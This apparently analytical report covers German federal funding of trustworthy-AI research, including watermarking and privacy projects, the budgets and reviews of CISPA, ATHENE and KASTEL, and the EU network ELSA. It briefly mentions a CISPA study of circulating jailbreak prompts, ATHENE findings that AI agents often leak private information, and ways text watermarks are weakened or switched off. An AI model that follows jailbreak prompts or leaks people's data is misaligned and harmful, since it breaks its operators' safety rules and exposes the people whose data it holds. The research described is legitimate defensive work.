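Such guarantees could help companies comply with the law. The planned European AI Act required high-risk systems to be robust and verifiable. In its AI action plan, the BMBF (2023) pointed out that researchers and standards bodies would have to translate these requirements into technical solutions and standards. Otherwise, it argued, requirements that nobody could technically meet would amount to a ban.

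The agency DLR Projektträger lists TRAITS in the first selection round of the Franco-German funding line and its sister project TRAIN ("trustworthy and robust artificial intelligence") in the second. Only these two of the 29 projects have "trustworthy" in their titles. The list does not include results, so judging the two grants requires finding papers that acknowledge them.

### Language models: Lantmark and SMARD-GOV

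Newer grants fund work on large language models. Lantmark, which runs from April 2025 to March 2028, studies the potential and limits of these models for watermarked text and speech. A watermark is a hidden pattern that lets a detector recognise AI output.

One common method of watermarking text uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and makes the model slightly favour one half. People writing without the key pick about half their words from the favoured halves. In a text of 200 words that is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for a count of 140. Short messages are hard to identify reliably, because in a text of 20 words the same proportion is only 14, and chance produces 14 or more in about one text in 17. Rewording also weakens the pattern, and people who run an open model on their own computers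 can switch the watermark off. Lantmark's results will be useful if it measures these limits well, even if it does not produce a better watermark.

SMARD-GOV, which runs from January 2025 to December 2027, aims to automate decision processes in public authorities with large language models while providing strong data protection. Protecting the data is difficult because language models can memorise passages from their training data and repeat them to strangers, which would be serious if the passages came from tax or welfare files.

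One possible protection is differential privacy, which the Bundesregierung named in 2021 among the methods for processing data confidentially. The software adds random noise during training so that the finished model depends very little on any one person. More exactly, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's record. A training method M satisfies differential privacy if, for every set S of possible results,

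P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

P stands for probability, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, adding a person's file can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely, so an outsider learns little about whether the file was there. The noise reduces accuracy, especially in rare cases, because it easily obscures a few examples. This is a drawback for a benefits office, since applicants with unusual circumstances also need accurate decisions.

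Protecting data also does not make a decision lawful, and a false explanation for a refusal would do as much harm here as in a bank. Both projects are still running and have not yet published their final reports.

### Privacy, law and ethics

In its 2021 programme, the government wanted lawyers, social scientists and ethicists to join IT security research and judge whether a technology endangers privacy or discriminates against people. It asked for particular care in sensitive areas such as choosing job applicants. The ministry (BMBF) had already tried this approach in its 2019 call *Mensch-Technik-Interaktion für digitale Souveränität*, on digital sovereignty, meaning people's ability to make informed decisions about their data.

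The call addressed the problem that people consent to the use of their data without reading the terms. The ministry offered to fund new ways of showing users what data a system collects, combines and passes on, as well as teaching tools such as simulations and games. Applicants had to explain how they would handle ethical, legal and social issues, especially when they tested products on people or collected large amounts of user data. Associations and other civil society groups could also apply.

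The ministry also had a commercial aim. It required businesses and researchers to cooperate to receive funding, and it expected products to sell better abroad if people understood and trusted them. This aim gives companies a reason to take ethics seriously, but it also makes projects less likely to conclude that a product should not exist.

The ministry planned a network to bring the findings into public debate and to support regulators, for example in applying European data protection law. The network had to coordinate all its activities closely with the ministry, which may have discouraged criticism of government policy. The effect of the grants is also hard for outsiders to check. Recipients must supply data for measuring success, but the ministry promised to publish it only in a form that does not identify people or organisations. An evaluation could therefore show how the call performed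 overall but not which project had improved a product.

A later BMBF call, *Unterstützung von Bürgerinnen und Bürgern bei der privaten IT-Sicherheit* (2020), was about helping citizens with their own IT security rather than about AI. The ministry cited the Corona-Warn-App, Germany's contact-tracing app. Experts considered its design secure and compliant with data protection law, but persuading the public still took enormous effort. Applicants had to consider social effects, evaluate their tools, and explain how the tools would keep helping people after the grant ended.

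The ministry has also funded Forum Privatheit and its successor, Plattform Privatheit, where lawyers, computer scientists, ethicists and social scientists study privacy together. They publish work including policy papers and conference volumes. The forum's spokesman, the lawyer Alexander Roßnagel, became data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2021, which brought expertise from the network into the enforcement of data protection law.

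The evidence is clearer for influence in the opposite direction, from ethical advice to research funding. In October 2019 the Data Ethics Commission, a government-appointed advisory body, recommended regulating algorithms according to their risk. The federal government then included the commission's five risk levels in the 2021 programme as a rough guide for judging the dangers of AI systems.

Two years later, the BMBF warned in the action plan that AI research was moving into private companies and that subjects of public importance, including the social and ethical effects of AI, could lose ground as a result. The ministry's AI budget had grown from €17.4 million in 2017 to €280.4 million in 2022, and it planned to spend €483.3 million in 2024. One of its goals was to demonstrate clear progress in explainability and trustworthiness. The yearly totals do not show how much went into ethics.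 A list of grants would not show the share that went to ethicists working inside technical projects.

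## The cybersecurity centres CISPA, ATHENE and KASTEL

The ministry also pays for AI research through three permanent cybersecurity centres, which all grew out of time-limited projects. In November 2010 the BMBF announced a competition for centres of IT security research, and Saarbrücken, Darmstadt and Karlsruhe won. BMBF's *Competence Centres for IT Security Research*, a flyer from March 2014, puts the ministry's support since 2011 at €17.2 million. The Darmstadt centre, then called EC SPRIDE, received €7.6 million, CISPA in Saarbrücken €5.6 million and KASTEL in Karlsruhe €4 million. The centres did not yet focus on AI, but worked on secure software design, threats to privacy and the protection of systems such as power grids.

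The centres became permanent in different legal forms. CISPA is now a company within the Helmholtz Association, a group of large public research centres. ATHENE, the national centre in Darmstadt, belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, which specialises in applied research, and KASTEL is an institute of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT). As a separate company, CISPA publishes its own audited accounts. Outsiders can find out less about ATHENE and KASTEL because their finances are included in those of much larger organisations.

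### CISPA's budget and its AI programme

CISPA is a non-profit limited company owned by the federal government and the state of Saarland. The federal government pays 90 per cent of its institutional funding and Saarland 10 per cent. According to CISPA's *Bericht zum Public Corporate Governance Kodex des Bundes*, 2024 was its sixth year as a full Helmholtz member, so it became one in 2019. It had 140 staff in October 2017 (Saarland Informatics Campus, *Das neue Helmholtz-Zentrum lockt IT-Experten ins Saarland*, 2017) and 725 by May 2026 (Klöckner, *Foundation Stone Laid for CISPA Research Campus in St. Ingbert*, 2026).

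CISPA's accounts, *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*, show institutional funding of €56.3 million for 2025, almost 19 per cent more than the year before. The centre also received €3.8 million in federal project grants and €6.9 million from other funders, part of which it passed on to partners. Staff cost €48.9 million. For 2026 the centre expects to need €79.0 million, including project grants.

Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), an entry in the parliamentary lobby register, lists about €12.5 million from Saarland for 2025, compared with €5.6 million of state income in the accounts. The difference is mainly due to a new campus, for which Saarland paid €7.2 million into the company's capital that year. The state has promised up to €350 million for the campus, so the ministry is not paying for the building.

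In 2023 CISPA began a programme on core computer science, cybersecurity and trustworthy AI, which received €3.9 million in 2024 and €9.8 million in 2025. The committee of CISPA's funders made the programme permanent only in June 2025, and cut its funding to €7.35 million a year from 2026. CISPA reports that it could not spend all of the 2025 money because it had not known whether the funding would continue. Although CISPA is a permanent centre, it faced the kind of uncertainty that researchers complained about in the 2022 dispute over project grants.

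The reduced programme is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the money CISPA expects to need in 2026. Many researchers outside the programme also work on machine learning, so this figure does not cover all of CISPA's AI research. CISPA does not publish a total for AI.

### The 2025 evaluation

The Helmholtz Association reviews the research of its centres every seven years. It commissioned an international panel to review CISPA, and the panel visited Saarbrücken from 4 to 6 June 2025 (Theobald, 2025, *CISPA Rated „Outstanding!“ in All Categories by International Review Panel*). The members came from universities including Cornell, ETH Zurich and KU Leuven. They read a report, heard presentations and questioned the researchers.

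The panel graded CISPA's six research areas on scientific achievements and their impact, originality and potential for innovation, and international reputation and competitiveness. It also looked at equality, support for young researchers and the transfer of results into practice, and it rated the AI programme separately. CISPA received the top grade, "Outstanding", in every category. The centre later put the number of categories at 19, probably three for each of the six areas plus one for the AI programme.

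On the Helmholtz scale, the top grade is for world leaders whose groundbreaking research influences their whole field and could transform society or the economy. The reviewers' universities make the verdict credible, but the published account of it was written by Theobald, who works in CISPA's communications department. CISPA's management report repeats the result. Auditors approved that report after checking it against the accounts and the law, but they did not review the science. The panel's own report may not be public, in which case outsiders cannot tell which AI results impressed the panel.

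Nineteen identical grades also do little to help funders divide money between subjects. The AI programme received the top grade in the same month that the funders made only three-quarters of its money permanent.

CISPA's researchers published 264 conference papers in 2025, down from 290 the year before, although institutional funding had grown. But the share at conferences with the highest rating in an international ranking rose from 59 to 68 per cent, and fewer papers at better conferences may well be an improvement. The figures cover all of CISPA's subjects, so they do not show how its AI research developed.

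### The decision to add €45 million a year

In June 2026 the BMFTR and Saarland decided to increase CISPA's funding permanently by about €45 million a year from 2029/30 (Klöckner, 2026, *Major funding decision*). The centre will get the money only if it becomes part of Helmholtz's regular funding. Helmholtz normally distributes its basic funding through shared research programmes, which CISPA has so far stayed outside because it is still growing. In its 2025 accounts, CISPA said it expected to need another strategic evaluation, which it would have to pass before expanding again.

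The accounts also mention an additional €40 million that the committee of funders approved in 2025. The federal government's share of the €45 million would be about €40 million, so the two figures may refer to the same increase.

The new money, added to CISPA's institutional funding for 2025, would give the centre about €101 million a year, an increase of 80 per cent. The increase equals more than three-quarters of the roughly €58 million a year in the 2021 IT security programme. This comparison indicates only scale, because the programme's figure is BMBF money for a limited period and for IT security research across Germany, while the CISPA figure includes Saarland's contribution, supports a single centre indefinitely and will buy less by 2030 than it would today. The announcement does not say how much of the increase will go to AI.

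### Testing whether a model reveals its training data

A model can reveal information about the people in its training data. Researchers test for this with membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular person's record was in that data. If a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone was in the data also reveals their diagnosis. Models tend to be more confident about examples they were trained on, so testers often set a confidence threshold and mark every record above it as a likely member.

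Average accuracy is a poor measure of the danger. Suppose a hospital trained a model on 1,000 patients, and an attacker has a list of 100,000 people that includes them. One test recognises 60 per cent of the patients but also marks 10 per cent of everyone else. It marks 600 patients and 9,900 others, so only about 6 per cent of the people it marks were patients. A second test recognises 5 per cent of the patients but marks only one in 10,000 of the others. It marks 50 patients and about 10 others, so about 83 per cent of the people it marks were patients. The second test misses most patients but is much more dangerous for the 50 it finds.

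If a model is trained with differential privacy, any such test can mark members at most e^ε times as often as non-members. With ε = 0.1, a test that wrongly marks 1 per cent of non-members can correctly mark at most about 1.1 per cent of members, which is hardly better than guessing. Developers of large models often choose a larger ε to preserve accuracy, which weakens the formal guarantee and makes practical tests more important.

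The ministry and the European Research Council have both funded research at CISPA on this problem. The ministry funded PriSyn, which ended in 2025 and aimed to make health data more useful while guaranteeing patients' privacy. It also funds ILLUMINATION, in which CISPA and partners including the Charité hospital in Berlin are developing technical tools and recommendations for using large language models in healthcare in line with data protection law. The European Research Council is providing about €1.5 million over five years for Privacy4FMs, which develops ways to protect sensitive data in large models and detect leaks.

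CISPA also lists the paper *Do Anything Now* among the results of its AI programme. Four CISPA researchers, including the centre's director, Michael Backes, studied publicly circulating prompts meant to make language models ignore their safety rules. The paper won an award for the best work on machine learning and security. The listing does not prove that the AI programme funded the paper.

### ATHENE

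ATHENE started in 2019 as an institution of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft. The state of Hesse had supported the work in Darmstadt since 2008 through its own research programme, according to Fraunhofer IGD's *National Research Center for Applied Cybersecurity ATHENE*. ATHENE's members are two Fraunhofer institutes, the Technical University of Darmstadt, Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences and now also Goethe University Frankfurt.

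The research ministry and Hesse's science ministry fund ATHENE together, but it is unclear how they split the cost. The centre had €12.5 million in 2019 and reported about €23 million for 2022. The two governments planned to reach €37 million in 2026, but it is unclear whether they kept to this plan.

A staff figure for ATHENE would be hard to compare with CISPA's, because ATHENE researchers can work for several member institutions at once. For example, the cryptographer Adi Akavia became both a professor at the Technical University of Darmstadt and a department head at a Fraunhofer institute at the beginning of 2026. Reitz (2026), in *New ATHENE professorship strengthens position as a leading cybersecurity research center*, describes ATHENE as Europe's largest cybersecurity research centre, but CISPA's institutional funding in 2025 was already well above the amount planned for ATHENE in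 2026.

ATHENE's research area Security and Privacy in Artificial Intelligence (SenPAI) covers both protecting machine learning and using it for security, according to ATHENE's *Security and transparency for AI-based solutions*. Other research areas also include AI projects. ATHENE's *Research Areas* lists a project on protecting language models from misleading evidence under trustworthy media, and others that deal with face recognition or medical texts. ATHENE does not publish a budget for SenPAI or for AI as a whole.

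One SenPAI result is TAVeer, a method for checking whether a particular person wrote a text. Such methods can easily confuse style with subject. Two people who write about football will use many of the same words, so software may wrongly conclude that one person wrote both texts. TAVeer is designed to ignore the topic. It is also designed to let people follow how it reached its decision, which matters when investigators have to justify a disputed result. The paper won a best paper award.

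Researchers in another project, DeCNeC, want AI to detect new images of child abuse without being trained on such images, because German law severely restricts their use for training. Software can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but finding new ones requires AI. The approach could be useful to police forces if an authorised body tests how many abuse images it misses and how many harmless ones it flags.

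ATHENE reports that its more recent research has shown that AI agents frequently disclose private information. How worrying this is depends on whether the agents did so during ordinary tasks or only when someone tried to trick them. Another recent project, SecureCoder, aims to build security into AI programming tools so that developers do not have to find flaws in the generated code afterwards.

In April 2025 ATHENE formed an alliance with DFKI, the AI research centre behind XAINES. The partners want to secure AI methods, defend against AI-based attacks and use AI to improve cybersecurity, according to ATHENE (2025). They plan joint projects, events and proposals for Germany's cybersecurity and AI strategies, but the announcement includes no budget. In September 2025 ATHENE held a public forum on AI and cybersecurity in Frankfurt with support from DFKI. The alliance could prevent the two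 centres from duplicating work, but it also means that two recipients of public research money will jointly advise on the strategies that influence future funding.

### KASTEL

KASTEL was founded on 28 February 2011. Its first task was to build three prototypes, for secure smart homes, secure cooperation in the cloud and video surveillance that respects data protection. Ten years later it became a permanent part of KIT as the Institute of Information Security and Dependability, and kept its old name. KIT's *10 Years of Work for Cybersecurity* (2021) adds that KASTEL would take part in the Helmholtz Association's research programmes. It therefore moved to the kind of regular funding that CISPA has yet to receive.

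KASTEL is the hardest of the three centres to assess. As an institute of KIT it has no company accounts, and its federal and state funding, its number of employees and the share of its work that concerns AI are unclear. The €4 million figure from its early years is too old to serve as an estimate of its current funding.

KASTEL's researchers study how to measure security, how to compute with confidential data, and how people and society affect security. They test their ideas in laboratories for energy, mobility and production. According to KIT, one of three current research lines in a group called TruST is "Trustworthy Agentic Systems". An AI agent can send messages, change files or operate machines, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has read its output. KASTEL's experience with power grids and factories should be useful here.

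KASTEL's best-known success is its "blurry box" method, which protects software against industrial espionage and won the German IT Security Prize in 2014. The prize is evidence that the original project grant paid for good security research, but the method has nothing to do with AI. To show that its AI research is also good, KASTEL would need comparable evidence, such as a test showing that its methods prevent agents from taking harmful actions without stopping them from doing their work.

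### ELSA and European money

CISPA also coordinates the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a research network that the EU funds through its Horizon Europe research programme. ELSA began in September 2022 with 26 founding members and had grown to 41 research institutions and companies by 2025. It was due to end in August 2025, but *European Research Network of Excellence “ELSA” Extended until August 2026* (Engel, 2025) reports that the European Commission extended it by a year without extra funding.

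By June 2025, more than 220 papers had acknowledged ELSA. Their subjects ranged from robust statistical models to explainable AI and ethics. Anyone can find these papers through the grant and check them, which is much harder for research that a centre pays for from its basic funding. The network also ran public benchmarks and gave twelve small companies €60,000 each to work with its researchers.

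The EU funds ELSA, so its results do not count as results of the ministry's funding, even when the researchers work at CISPA. CISPA received about €4.2 million from the EU in 2025 for 22 projects, including ELSA and Privacy4FMs. The ministry can still claim an indirect contribution, because its permanent funding pays for much of the staff and administration that CISPA needs to lead a European network.

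### Permanent centres compared with grants

The main argument for permanent centres is that they help to recruit and keep researchers. CISPA hired seven senior scientists in 2025 and lost five, so it has to keep recruiting just to maintain its size. An international researcher is more likely to move to Saarbrücken for a lasting position than for a three-year grant. Secure funding also lets research groups take on questions that may produce no results for years. A permanent centre could also have continued work on a prototype such as the XAPS dashboard after the grant ended.

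Centres can also react faster. According to Fraunhofer IGD, ATHENE can quickly start projects in response to new vulnerabilities or attacks. Under a normal funding call, attackers may have changed their methods before researchers receive a grant.

Permanent funding also attracts other money. In 2025, CISPA received about 19 cents in project grants for each euro of institutional funding. Apple is paying more than €900,000 for a CISPA project on language models for languages with little training data. This shows that other funders have confidence in the centre, although some of them might have supported the same scientists at a university.

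The main disadvantage is that the money is concentrated in one centre. Under the terms of the 2023 call on resilient models, €45 million a year would support about 67 three-year projects of the maximum size at a time, at universities across the country. Some would fail, but together they would test a wider range of ideas than a single centre can. However, the ministry might not have spent the money on AI grants if it had not promised it to CISPA.

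The centres also have close ties to the ministry that funds them. The federal government is responsible for most of CISPA's budget, and the ministry has a representative on its supervisory board. Until September 2025 the representative was Tina Klüwer, a department head at the ministry who in 2024 also sat on KIT's supervisory board. CISPA disclosed her holding both seats as a departure from federal guidelines, which advise against holding such posts at major competitors. The arrangement can help the ministry coordinate research, but a university without a centre has no comparable access to the ministry.

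The funding is also harder to trace. CISPA counts the European grant for Privacy4FMs as a success of its AI programme, which the federal government and Saarland fund. The European and German funders can each reasonably claim some of the credit, but adding up their results would count the same research twice.

The ministry could reduce this problem by asking the centres to publish their yearly spending on AI and the papers it supported. Without this information, outsiders depend largely on the Helmholtz reviews. On the seven-year cycle, CISPA's next full review is due around 2032, two or three years after the additional €45 million is supposed to start.
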